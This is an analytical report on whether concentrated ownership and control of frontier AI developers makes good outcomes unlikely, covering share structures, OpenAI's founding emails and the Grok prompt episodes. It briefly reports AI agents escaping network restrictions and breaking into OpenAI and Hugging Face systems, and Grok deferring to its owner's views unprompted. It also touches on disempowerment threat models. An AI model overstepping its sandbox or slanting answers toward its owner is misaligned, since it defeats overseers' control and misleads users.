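# Does ownership of frontier AI by a few wealthy people make good outcomes unlikely?

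## What exactly does the claim say?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. One model can write software, read contracts and help with scientific research. Very few organisations can afford to build one. Andy Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* puts the full cost of training a new version in the billions of dollars. In 2025 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, counted six key companies: Microsoft, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. Chinese companies compete with cheaper models, but there are few developers (companies that train frontier models) by any count.

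Critics look at that list and the people at the top of it, and expect AI to turn out badly for nearly everyone else. In a June 2026 New York Times article, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Senator Bernie Sanders asks whether "a handful of billionaires" will determine the future of humanity. That worry combines several claims, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

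### Ownership, control and wealth

Here, ownership means a right to a share of a company's profits and value. Control means the power to make or block the company's decisions, through votes, board seats or executive office. Wealth means the total value of what a person owns. One person may have all three in a family bakery, but at the leading AI developers, having one does not always mean having the others.

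The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI's commercial company and can remove them, yet it owns only about a quarter of the stock, according to Alnoor Ebrahim (2026) of Tufts University. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake, elects a majority of the board, so it has control without ownership. However, a supermajority of Anthropic's investors can terminate this arrangement, Fortune (2026) reported. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, in a paper summarised by Governance Intelligence, point out that investors in both companies supply the capital but lack the final word on how much profit to give up for the mission. Many billionaires have neither a stake in any AI developer nor a say in how one is run.

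So a list of a company's rich shareholders does not show who runs it, and taking away their shares would not necessarily take away anyone's control.

Power is concentrated when a few people can decide matters for many others without effective checks. The lack of checks matters most. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), a paper on human rights in the European Union, argues that the problems are worst where people cannot understand a decision, negotiate terms, change providers or get a review. A very large company could still allow all of these. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, uses a looser definition that covers both who owns or can use powerful AI and the inequality that results. That may suit a survey, but using it here would assume the answer, because the definition already includes the harm.

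### An old worry at OpenAI

The people who built these companies worried about this long before Sanders did. In May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". The message is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of correspondence that came out during a later lawsuit. A month after that message, Altman suggested an alternative to control by one company, in which a foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Where it was unclear what that required, Altman would decide together with four billionaires: Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz.

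OpenAI began as a nonprofit in December 2015. Its announcement promised to build value "for everyone rather than shareholders" and to see AI "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible" (OpenAI, 2015). The press release reproduced in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) has "as is possible safely", a qualification missing from the version now on OpenAI's site. The qualification is useful because spreading a dangerous technology widely can conflict with keeping it safe. Musk stated the purpose more bluntly in April 2016, writing that the power of AI should be "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person" and "That is why we created OpenAI."

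By the summer of 2017, OpenAI's founders had decided they needed billions of dollars for computing power, and they began negotiating over a for-profit company. Musk wanted more than half the shares and to be chief executive. In an email of 13 September, he proposed a board on which he would "unequivocally have initial control", with his influence falling to about 25% once the board had grown to sixteen. Ownership and control were already hard to tell apart. Greg Brockman, another founder, discussed the terms by text with Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between with Musk, and one of them asked what use a percentage of the shares was if the board had all the power.

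A week later Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the research director, sent an email headed "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that the deal gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do.) They objected to building "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to" when other structures were available, but they did not accuse him of planning a tyranny. They also questioned Altman's motives, saying they could not understand why he wanted so badly to be chief executive, as ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* noted. Musk replied within ten minutes that discussions were over, and resigned as co-chair the following February.

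Some caution is needed with these messages because OpenAI (2024) published them while Musk was suing it, under a heading that accused him of demanding "absolute control". In his own email, on the same page, Musk wrote that his initial control "will change quickly". *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (OPB, 2026) reports that a judge dismissed Musk's claims on 18 May 2026 after a jury found that he had sued too late. According to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026), the jury never ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit origins. The emails are good evidence that the founders took one-person control seriously as a danger, but they don't reliably show what Musk would have done with it.

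### Who makes the claim now, and who rejects it

Sanders asks, "Who will own and control that future?" and proposes a bill that would place half the stock of the big AI companies in a public fund. The AI Now Institute argues more broadly that AI "is fundamentally about concentration of power in the hands of Big Tech", and that this would be so "whether or not the technology even works well". Its concern would apply even without superhuman machines, as long as a few firms controlled data, computing power and customers. Konwinski, who takes the catastrophic risks of AI seriously, writes that "good intentions are not a governance system", though he considers many leaders of the frontier companies thoughtful and serious.

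Defenders of private development oppose giving the government a stake in AI companies. *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence*, from the free-market think tank R Street, argues that this would "politicize the American technology industry". It says lenders and shareholders would expect a bailout and stop watching the managers closely, and a president facing an election would want the companies to keep paying out to voters, whatever risks that took. *Don’t fall for Bernie Sanders’s authoritarian AI power grab*, an opinion piece in the conservative Washington Examiner, adds that seven companies with the same federal shareholder would largely act in concert. On this view, rivalry between private companies is a check on each of them, and public ownership would remove it. Neither piece denies that the present owners have a great deal of power, but both argue that public ownership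 would be worse.

Altman, who heads OpenAI, a leading developer, agrees with Sanders that control of AI by a few people would be bad. They disagree about whether OpenAI is part of the problem and how to prevent such control. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) said that key decisions about AI should not be "just made by AI labs". Six weeks later, on 8 June 2026, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) said that OpenAI does not want to "see power concentrated among a few companies, governments, or individuals". The June post came out alongside the news that OpenAI had filed to sell shares to the public (Business Today, *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power*, 2026). By September Altman was saying that the sale would be delayed amid concerns about AI safety (Berkowitz and Phifer, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*, 2026). A statement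 of values from a company with shares to sell is not binding and is weak evidence of how the company will behave.

### The argument in five steps

Spelled out, the critics' argument runs like this:

1. A few people control the developers of frontier models.
2. Whoever controls a developer controls its models.
3. Whoever controls the models has power over society.
4. Those people would use that power badly, or without answering to anyone.
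5. Nothing would stop them in time.

Each step needs its own evidence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes this point about arguments concerning AI catastrophe in general: support for one link in a pathway does not carry over to the whole pathway. Proof that a founder can outvote every other shareholder does not show whether that founder can get a model to do anything in particular. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes technical control from institutional control. Technical control is whether anyone can monitor, constrain or stop an AI system, and institutional control is whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that someone should. One can exist without the other. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and tests got around network restrictions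 and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps, and the same people controlled OpenAI as a company before and after.

The claim about misuse uses "or" to join two different claims. The first predicts that powerful people will behave badly, while the second, that they will answer to nobody, is about institutions and could be true even if they behave well. Konwinski's example is an Anthropic policy that could quietly worsen a model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed it after criticism. Konwinski objected less to the decision than to the company's assumption that "the decision was theirs to make". Anyone who finds this persuasive doesn't need to assume that powerful people will behave badly, but the harm they have identified is that people lose their say,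 which is far less serious than a catastrophe.

Suppose each of the five steps has an 80% chance of being true and the steps are independent, meaning that whether one is true doesn't affect the chance that the others are. The chance that all five are true is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so someone who finds every step convincing should still think the whole argument more likely to fail than to succeed. If each step has a 90% chance, the figure rises to about 59%. The argument has even odds when each step has a chance of about 87%.

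Independence is a large assumption, however. The 33% figure is correct if 80% is the chance of each step given that all the earlier ones hold. But people usually judge the steps one at a time, and five separate judgements of 80% are compatible with a combined chance anywhere from zero to 80%. It is 80% if the steps always all hold or all fail together, and zero if exactly one of them fails in every case. A common cause raises the combined chance. If there is a 50% chance that AI becomes so powerful that each step is 98% likely, and a 50% chance that it stays ordinary enough for each to be 62% likely, the average for every step is still 80%, but the chance that all five hold is about 50%.

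There are reasons to expect something like this. In 2017 Musk apparently told his co-founders that their ability to leave was their greatest power. Sutskever and Brockman disagreed, because once a company was on track to AGI it would "be much more important than any individual". If they were right, the progress that gives models power over society also weakens the staff's leverage over the boss. They also suspected that someone who fights this hard for control will be reluctant to give it up later. The dependence can also work the other way, because crude abuse is easy to see, and a government that would tolerate a discreet owner might move quickly against a brazen one.

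Bad outcomes can also happen without the five-step chain. Sienicki and Sienicki also list AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, failures inside organisations and unsafe deployment under competition, none of which requires a powerful person with bad intentions. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a case close to the present one. In September 2026 the leaders of the largest developers said publicly that AI was improving too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. Each may act in good faith and still move faster than any of them thinks wise. If the chain has a 33% chance of happening and an independent route to disaster has a 30% chance, the chance of at least one is 53%. Refuting the critics' argument would therefore not show that things will go well, but a danger that would be just as great under any owner is not a reason to object to ownership by a few wealthy people.

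### What "unlikely" and "good" mean

The word "unlikely" can mean that good outcomes have less than an even chance under the present ownership, or that they are less likely than they would be under some other arrangement. Neither implies the other. If the chance of a good outcome is 70% now and would be 85% under public ownership, Sanders has a strong case for change even though good outcomes are likely. If the chance is 20% now and would be 10% under public ownership, good outcomes are unlikely, but keeping the present owners is still better than switching.

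Most public arguments on this question are comparisons, even when they sound absolute. Altman's 2015 email about Google and R Street's case against Sanders are both examples. To show that ownership by a few wealthy people *makes* good outcomes unlikely, a critic has to show that good outcomes are unlikely under such ownership and that a realistic alternative would have made them more likely.

In this report, a "good outcome" means that there is no catastrophe, the benefits reach most people, and the public keeps a say in what happens. Altman and Pachocki ask for all three when they write of systems that stay safe and under human control, gains that are widely shared, and public oversight. Sanders seems unlikely to object, so it is fair to hold both sides to this standard. An outcome can meet some of these conditions and fail others. Sienicki and Sienicki define permanent human disempowerment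 as the irreversible loss of meaningful influence over civilisation's direction, and they allow that people might be alive and prosperous throughout. For example, if an AI company sent people a yearly cheque but nobody outside it could challenge its decisions, the benefits would be shared but the public would have no say.

If a good outcome requires all three parts, the critics' conclusion is easier to reach, because the optimists now have to multiply probabilities, which is what weakened the critics' argument. Someone who gives each part an independent 80% chance should give a good outcome about a 51% chance.

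## Who owns the leading AI companies, and who controls them?

The first step in the critics' argument, that a few people control the developers of frontier models, is the easiest of the five to check. Companies that sell shares to the public have to publish who holds the votes. Anthropic and SpaceX, the rocket company that owns Musk's xAI, did so for the first time in 2026. Private companies publish much less, so some figures for OpenAI and DeepSeek are estimates or at least a year old.

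### How a minority owner gets a majority of the votes

In the simplest kind of company, each share has one vote, so a shareholder needs more than half of the shares to be certain of control. With dual-class shares, some shares carry more votes than others. Usually the founder keeps shares with ten votes each, and the public buys shares with one.

Suppose a company has 100 shares. The founder owns 40, with ten votes each, and other investors own 60, with one vote each. The founder then has 400 of the 460 votes, or 87%, but only 40% of the company's value, and can outvote the other investors even if they all vote together.

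The founder can have a majority of the votes with far fewer than 40 of the hundred shares. If the founder owns a fraction *f* of the shares, each with ten votes, and everyone else's shares have one vote each, the founder has a majority whenever 10*f* is greater than 1 − *f*, which means whenever *f* is above one eleventh, or about 9.1%. Ten shares are enough (100 votes against 90), but nine are not (90 against 91).

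Issuing new shares reduces a founder's control only slowly. The founder with 40 shares would keep a majority of the votes until the company had issued another 340 one-vote shares, more than quadrupling its total number of shares.

Dual-class share structures are common among technology companies. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of stock. So did 41% of all new listings, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Ritter also found that dual-class technology companies beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while single-class ones trailed by 2.4 points. These returns are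 a decent answer to investors who worry about losing money under an all-powerful founder, but they don't address Sanders's concern about people who own no shares.

Nasdaq's rules call a company "controlled" if a single person, group or other company has more than half of the votes for directors. A controlled company may go without some of the usual protections, such as having a majority of independent directors on the board and having independent directors set executives' pay. SpaceX and Anthropic are both controlled companies, although control works very differently in each.

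### SpaceX

SpaceX listed on Nasdaq on 12 June 2026. It has Class A shares, which the public can buy and which carry one vote each, and Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, according to its *Form S-1* (2026), the document it had to file before selling stock. The newest count, in SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter that ended on 30 September, lists 8.25 billion Class A shares and 5.33 billion Class B shares as of 15 October. Class B therefore made up 39% of the shares and had 87% of the votes, almost exactly as in the invented example above.

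Published figures for Musk's stake in SpaceX differ, mostly because they count different things. In August he disclosed a 48.4% stake and more than 82% of the votes to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, according to trend.at's *Pflichtmitteilung* (2026). The Chinese financial site 金融界, in *SEC文件揭晓马斯克SpaceX(SPCX.US)持股家底* (2026), says the 48.4% represents about 6.42 billion shares at 30 June and includes options and stock units, which are rights to receive shares later. It puts his share of the votes above 85%.

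By the October share count, Musk would have about 46% of the issued shares and 88% of the votes if he owned every Class B share and the 849 million Class A shares he reported in the summer. Those figures are upper limits, so he owns somewhat less than half of SpaceX and has between 82% and 88% of the votes, a large majority either way.

Musk's power over the board is even more secure than his power over ordinary votes, because Class B holders elect a majority of the directors by themselves. He chooses those directors while he holds most of Class B, and the rest while he holds a majority of all votes. Half of Class B is just under 20% of the company, so he could give up more than half of his shares and still pick most of the board.

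Musk is also chief executive, chief technology officer and chairman, as Digital Journal's *All in on Musk, SpaceX's self-declared 'dream weaver'* (2026) noted on the eve of the listing. At most companies, the board can dismiss even a chief executive who holds most of the votes, and the founder would then have to elect a new board to regain the job. At SpaceX, only holders of Class B shares can remove Musk, so in practice he cannot be removed without his own vote. Shareholders with a legal complaint must take it to private arbitration instead of court. Pension funds wrote to SpaceX about its governance on 13 May, a week before it filed the S-1 publicly, and the listing went ahead within a month.

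SpaceX's growth is unlikely to weaken Musk's control. The company paid for Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, with $60 billion of its own stock, and 金融界 reports that this reduced Musk's share of the votes by less than one percentage point. For Class B shares to lose their majority of the votes, SpaceX would have to issue about 45 billion new Class A shares, more than three times all the shares it has now.

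Even Musk may need other people to agree to a deal in which he is on both sides. He also runs Tesla, and held just under 20% of its shares in June. Tesla and SpaceX discussed a merger but ended the talks in December after special committees at both companies failed to agree on valuation and terms, according to *Tesla, SpaceX end talks to combine companies over core disagreement* (Betz, 2026).

### Anthropic

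Shares with ten votes each would not have kept Anthropic's founders in control for long, because the founders own too little of the company. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has about 2%, one of the smallest stakes of any founder-chief executive to take a company public in recent decades, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. The other six founders each have roughly the same stake, about 240 million shares. That is worth about $20 billion at the $83 price that Anthropic (2026) set the day before trading began on 19 November.

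Together the seven hold about 13% of the stock. If their shares had carried ten votes each and everyone else's one, they would have started with about 59% of the votes. But they have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, and doing so would have cut their portion of the votes to about 21%.

Anthropic separated votes from ownership by issuing a single Class F share to a company that the seven founders own. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1* (2026) gives that share 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, but no right to any profit. New stock cannot dilute those votes. Holders of Class A shares, the kind sold to the public, divide the other 49.9%. Investors bought 1.127 billion of these shares for about $94 billion, based on figures Anthropic (2026) published when the sale closed. Anthropic had warned them that they "generally will not be able to affect the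 outcome of any matter" put to a vote.

No founder controls the Class F share alone. Lichtenberg explains that if most of the founders cannot agree on how to use it, its votes divide in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes. Four founders who agree can therefore decide a shareholder vote while holding about 7% of the stock among them. If no four agree, outside investors decide. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, who is president and chairs the board, need at least two of the other five founders to agree with them. The share lapses when fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days.

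But shareholder votes don't decide who fills most of the board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has its own single share, Class T, which also has no right to profits and which never expires. With it the trust can appoint and remove four of the seven directors, and the founders' votes decide the other three, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. In October the trust had four trustees and one empty seat:

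- Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs it and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, former chairman of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist

On paper, then, directors chosen by four people with no money at stake could outvote the founders' directors and dismiss Amodei. But I would not call the trust the controlling party on that basis, because the founders and employees together can overrule it, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing by the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026). Anthropic has also created Class E shares for its employees, which carry votes on a few limited matters. Mowshowitz expects the founders to "largely run Anthropic indefinitely" and the trust to take over only when enough of them have left.

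The founders also helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He found no explicit rule in the prospectus that the board, rather than management, decides whether to release a powerful but dangerous model. The trustees' appointment right gives them a say over who runs the company, which is much less power than a say over its daily decisions.

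### OpenAI

OpenAI has no founder with a block of votes. The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the stock but controls every seat on the commercial board, as a 2025 memorandum with California's attorney general confirms. The holders of the other 74% cannot choose any directors.

Control therefore rests with the Foundation's board, which chooses its own successors and has no shareholders or members to answer to. It also overlaps heavily with the board of the company it oversees. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors who sit on both, "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." But Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's safety committee, serves only on the Foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026, attends the commercial board without a vote. Under the memorandum, Kolter's committee can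 halt the release of a model. Unless it steps in, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

Altman told a US Senate committee in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. If that is still true, he is the clearest example of someone whose power comes from his position as chief executive rather than from ownership. The board can remove him, as it did for four days in November 2023.

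OpenAI has delayed its listing, so outsiders cannot yet check his holding, or anyone else's, in a prospectus. *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* (Siegler, 2026) gives the best public breakdown of OpenAI's other shareholders, which Siegler worked out in March from funding announcements and company disclosures. Microsoft had 27% after the company's restructuring in 2025, and Siegler estimates that new investment has since reduced this to about 23%. He puts SoftBank, the Japanese investment company, at 13%, Amazon at 6% and the chipmaker Nvidia at 4%. These figures are rough, and Siegler assumes that Amazon will eventually invest all of the $50 billion it has promised, most of which is conditional.

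### Rivals as shareholders

If Siegler's estimates are right, four large companies own or will own about 46% of OpenAI, and some of them also own stock in Anthropic. Amazon has 14.6% of Anthropic and Google has 13.4%, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and several other chip companies bought more stock in a $26 billion private sale alongside the listing. Amazon also holds notes that it can exchange for shares, but only while its stake is at or below 12%. Converting all of them would raise its stake to 23.6%.

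Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have invested in both of the best-known independent developers. Amazon and Google also sell models that compete with Anthropic's. These ties are evidence against treating the six or seven leading developers as separate rivals.

However, these stakes bring almost no formal control. Amazon and Google hold only Class N stock in Anthropic, which has no votes except where the law requires them and converts to ordinary Class A stock if sold to an unaffiliated buyer. At OpenAI, the Foundation holds the appointment power, so Microsoft has no comparable control.

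Their commercial leverage is probably more important. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the computing power. About 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who bought its models through cloud companies' marketplaces, up from 11% in 2023. Anthropic warns investors that the cloud companies can see its prices and may put their own need for chips first, and that the resulting conflicts of interest are "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into such deals when she chaired the Federal Trade Commission, makes a similar complaint. A supplier in this position can put pressure on a company, but it can't replace the chief executive or order the release of a model.

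### Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft

Ownership and control are simpler at the older technology companies. Benzinga reports that Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes at Meta through shares that carry ten votes each. If he owns all of these shares and no others, the formula above implies he owns about 13% of the company. Meta's board could legally dismiss him as chief executive, but he could then vote in a new board.

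Alphabet, which owns Google and its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, has three classes of shares, which carry ten votes, one vote and no votes per share. According to the company's annual report for 2024, its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together held just over half of the votes, though neither had a majority alone. Together they could remove the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, but if they disagreed, the other shareholders' votes would decide the matter.

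Microsoft is the exception among the American companies. It has one class of shares, with one vote per share, and no shareholder comes close to a majority. Its largest shareholders are fund managers such as Vanguard and BlackRock, which invest other people's savings.

### DeepSeek and Alibaba

Founder control also occurs outside the United States. Liang Wenfeng founded both DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund from which DeepSeek grew. He owned about 84% of DeepSeek, according to Chinese company records that journalists examined in early 2025. New investors may have changed that since then, but a stake that large let him control the company without special shares.

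Alibaba, the e-commerce group that develops the Qwen models, gives each ordinary share one vote, but a small group of senior managers keeps control. This group, the Alibaba Partnership, has the right to nominate a majority of the directors. Shareholders vote on the nominees, but if they reject one, the partnership can appoint someone else until the next annual meeting. Shareholders can remove the nomination right only with 95% of the votes.

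### One person, a small group, or neither

| Developer | Largest economic owners | Who holds the votes | Who picks the board | Who can dismiss the chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX (xAI) | Musk, somewhat under half | Musk, 82–88% | Musk | Class B holders only, in effect Musk |
| Anthropic | Amazon 14.6%, Google 13.4%; the seven founders about 13% together | The founders jointly, 50.1% through Class F, plus their Class A votes | The trust picks four directors; the founders' votes decide three | The board |
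| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation 26%, Microsoft about 23% (estimate) | The Foundation, for the choice of directors | The Foundation | The board |
| Meta | Outside investors; Zuckerberg about 13% (implied) | Zuckerberg, about 60% | Zuckerberg | The board, which Zuckerberg can replace |
| Alphabet | Outside investors | Page and Brin, just over half together (2024) | Page and Brin, if they agree | The board, which Page and Brin can replace |
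| Microsoft | Fund managers and other investors | All shareholders, by number of shares | Shareholders | The board |
| DeepSeek | Liang, about 84% (early 2025) | Liang | Liang | Liang, who runs it himself |
| Alibaba | Outside investors | All shareholders, by number of shares | The partnership nominates a majority | The board |

One wealthy person controls each of SpaceX, Meta and, according to the 2025 records, DeepSeek. SpaceX is the clearest case because Musk controls the votes and the board, holds the top jobs, and can't be removed by anyone else. Meta's board at least has the legal power to act before Zuckerberg does.

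Two wealthy people control Alphabet and seven control Anthropic, but comparing the companies favors neither side of the argument. Page and Brin's votes come with shares they own. Anthropic's founders would keep their deciding vote even if they lost nearly all their wealth, and they share power over the company with trustees who have no stake in it. Alibaba is a similar case, although its partners' power comes from their membership in the partnership rather than their fortunes.

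A small group controls OpenAI, since at most about a dozen people choose its directors and nobody outside that group elects them. But their control doesn't come from being rich or owning the company, so an objection specifically to billionaire owners wouldn't apply to OpenAI. Microsoft is controlled neither by a small group nor by billionaire owners.

So the critics' first step is true of nearly every leading developer if it means that a few people are in control, but of only about half if it means that a few rich people control them through ownership.

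## Can an owner decide what a model says and does?

The second step in the critics' argument is that whoever controls a developer controls its models. This is clearly true of most products, since an owner who wants red cars can tell the factory to paint them red. But nobody writes a language model's answers in advance. The developer trains the model until it usually behaves as intended, then gives it instructions. An owner can interfere at every stage, but the results differ greatly from one stage to another.

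### How a company shapes a model

A new model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of writing, and from this it picks up facts, habits of speech and political assumptions. The company chooses the collection, but changing it means training the model again, which takes months, many engineers and a great deal of computing power.

Next, people or other AI models compare the model's answers, and further training on this feedback makes the preferred kind more likely. Some companies write principles for this stage, such as rules on what the model should refuse and how it should handle politics. One person can edit those principles in an afternoon, but the edit has little effect until staff retrain the model on them, which usually takes weeks or months.

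Changing the system prompt is much faster. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions, in ordinary language, that the model receives before each conversation. One employee with the right permissions can install a new version in minutes, and it takes effect immediately. A company can also quickly change which sources a model searches, which features it offers and who may use it. The same model may answer a question sent through an API, the interface software developers use, but refuse it in the public chat app.

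But a system prompt adds only a page or so of instructions to a model that has already learned from trillions of words. It doesn't undo that training, and the people who write the prompt can't always predict its effect.

### Grok in 2025

xAI's Grok is the best test case. Musk controls its developer more completely than anyone controls most of the others, he has strong political opinions, and Grok replies to people in public on X, his social network, where its mistakes are easy to see.

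In February 2025 Igor Babuschkin, xAI's head of engineering, said that someone had changed Grok's prompt to exclude "sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation" (Finke and Casper, *Corporate Loyalty*, 2026). The company called the change unauthorised, according to The Decoder (2025).

On 14 May, Grok began telling users about "white genocide", the claim that white South Africans face a campaign of extermination, whatever they had asked. One person who wanted to confirm the baseball player Max Scherzer's salary got an explanation of attacks on white farmers, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. Gizmodo reported that xAI said someone had got around its review process at about 3:15 that morning and changed the prompt to direct Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic". xAI reversed the change and promised to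 publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and to stop employees from editing them without review, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

xAI did not name the person. Musk had posted on the same theme himself, so many people suspected him, but there is no public proof. If he ordered the change, an owner can put his politics into a widely used chatbot overnight. If he didn't, someone else could do it without his knowledge, and he had less control than his title suggested. As propaganda it was a failure in either case. Grok called the claim "highly debated", the replies were absurdly out of place, and they stopped within hours.

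The episode on 8 July was worse. Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler, though xAI's account suggests that nobody intended this. Musk had complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media", but Fortune (2025) found it unclear whether he was driving the changes at xAI. xAI's engineers experimented with the prompt to find the cause and blamed three passages, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and be engaging. None of the three mentions Jews or Hitler, and someone who only wanted a blunter chatbot could have written them all.

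The day after those posts, xAI released Grok 4, and users noticed that it sometimes searched X for Musk's opinions before giving its own. In *Grok*, Willison (2025) asked it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and it searched Musk's posts on the first attempt. The Decoder reported that it did the same when asked about abortion and the First Amendment, but not when asked about the best type of mango. Grok 4's system prompt did not include an instruction to consult Musk's views. The most likely explanation is that the model had learned who owned xAI and searched for his views when pressed for an opinion. xAI then changed the prompt to require independent analysis. Apparently, a model can defer to its owner without being told to, and sometimes when the owner doesn't want it to.

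### Grok in 2026

On 21 October 2026, just before the American midterm elections, Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 races. It asked three times per race through the companies' APIs, with web search on, and told the models not to hedge. When Grok named a major-party candidate, it picked the Republican 92% of the time, while GPT picked the Democrat 97% of the time.

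Those percentages leave out refusals, which were common. The counts in *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) imply that Grok recommended a Republican in 66% of all its responses, including refusals, and GPT recommended a Democrat in 75%. The public chat apps for both models declined to answer at all, though Parikh later got around this with simple prompts.

Parikh then turned off web search for 30 of the races and supplied the candidates' names. GPT still picked the Democrat in 24 of them. Grok refused in 27 and chose the Democrat in the other three, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). In a larger run without search, Grok refused all three times it was asked in 441 of the 479 races. So Grok's Republican lean seems to come mainly from what it looks up, and GPT's lean from its training. Grok's sources included X in 41% of answers and a Christian conservative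 voter guide in 39%. Each request to Grok also carried about 1,240 tokens (words or pieces of words) that the researchers had not written and could not read. Parikh suspects these were hidden instructions, but they could also be routine directions for using the search tool.

Bot Mutiny notes that Musk gave upwards of $445 million to support Republicans in these elections, but his donations may not explain why his model leaned towards them. OpenAI's model leaned further towards the Democrats than Musk's did towards the Republicans, even though Altman said he was putting no money into the 2026 elections and has supported more Republicans in recent years. So a model's partisan lean is poor evidence that its owner wanted it. Grok has also leaned the other way. In November 2025 the conservative site PJ Media (2025) complained that Grok, given sample ballots, recommended a straight Democratic ticket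 in Virginia and Governor Gavin Newsom's redistricting measure in California. In the company Vetto's June 2026 benchmark of long conversations about elections, Grok 4.3 was the most neutral model, passing 72% of the time against 57% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 34% for GPT-5.5.

Grokipedia, the online encyclopedia that xAI's model writes, has a clearer slant. In *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, Koch and Posztos (2026) ran a text classifier over politicians' biographies to estimate whether each sentence's author supported conservatives or liberals. Grokipedia's biography was further right than Wikipedia's for 89% of Republicans and 53% of Democrats. But the main pattern was that Grokipedia exaggerated the differences between politicians. Politicians with more conservative voting records had more conservative biographies, and this relationship was about twice as steep as on Wikipedia.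 The biographies of very liberal politicians were further left than on Wikipedia.

Koch and Posztos also checked for personal favours to Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee had spent heavily. Entries on Republicans in 27 such races shifted right by 0.172 on their scale, compared with 0.156 for 31 Republicans in comparable races without its money. Chance could easily explain that difference, although samples this small could miss a modest favour. Musk's influence may be easier to see in individual entries. *What did Elon change?*, a 2025 analysis by Triedman and Mantzarlis, found that the article on the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, repeated an accusation that Musk had made against him.

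Companies have firmer control over what a model can do than over its opinions. Around the end of 2025, Grok was editing photographs of real people, including children, to undress them. According to Techdirt, Musk at first joined in, asking Grok to put his own head on a picture of a man in a bikini. After an outcry, Techdirt says, he warned that people misusing it would "suffer consequences". New Mexico has since sued him personally, alongside his companies, alleging that they ignored warnings from staff, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026). No court has ruled on that allegation. Still, a company can switch off a photo-editing feature, so its owner is easier to hold responsible for the feature than for a model's stray political opinion.

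Musk cannot even reliably stop Grok from posting offensive claims about him. IBTimes UK (2026) reported that users made it do so in August 2026 by exploiting a loophole involving their X profiles.

### Do models share their makers' views?

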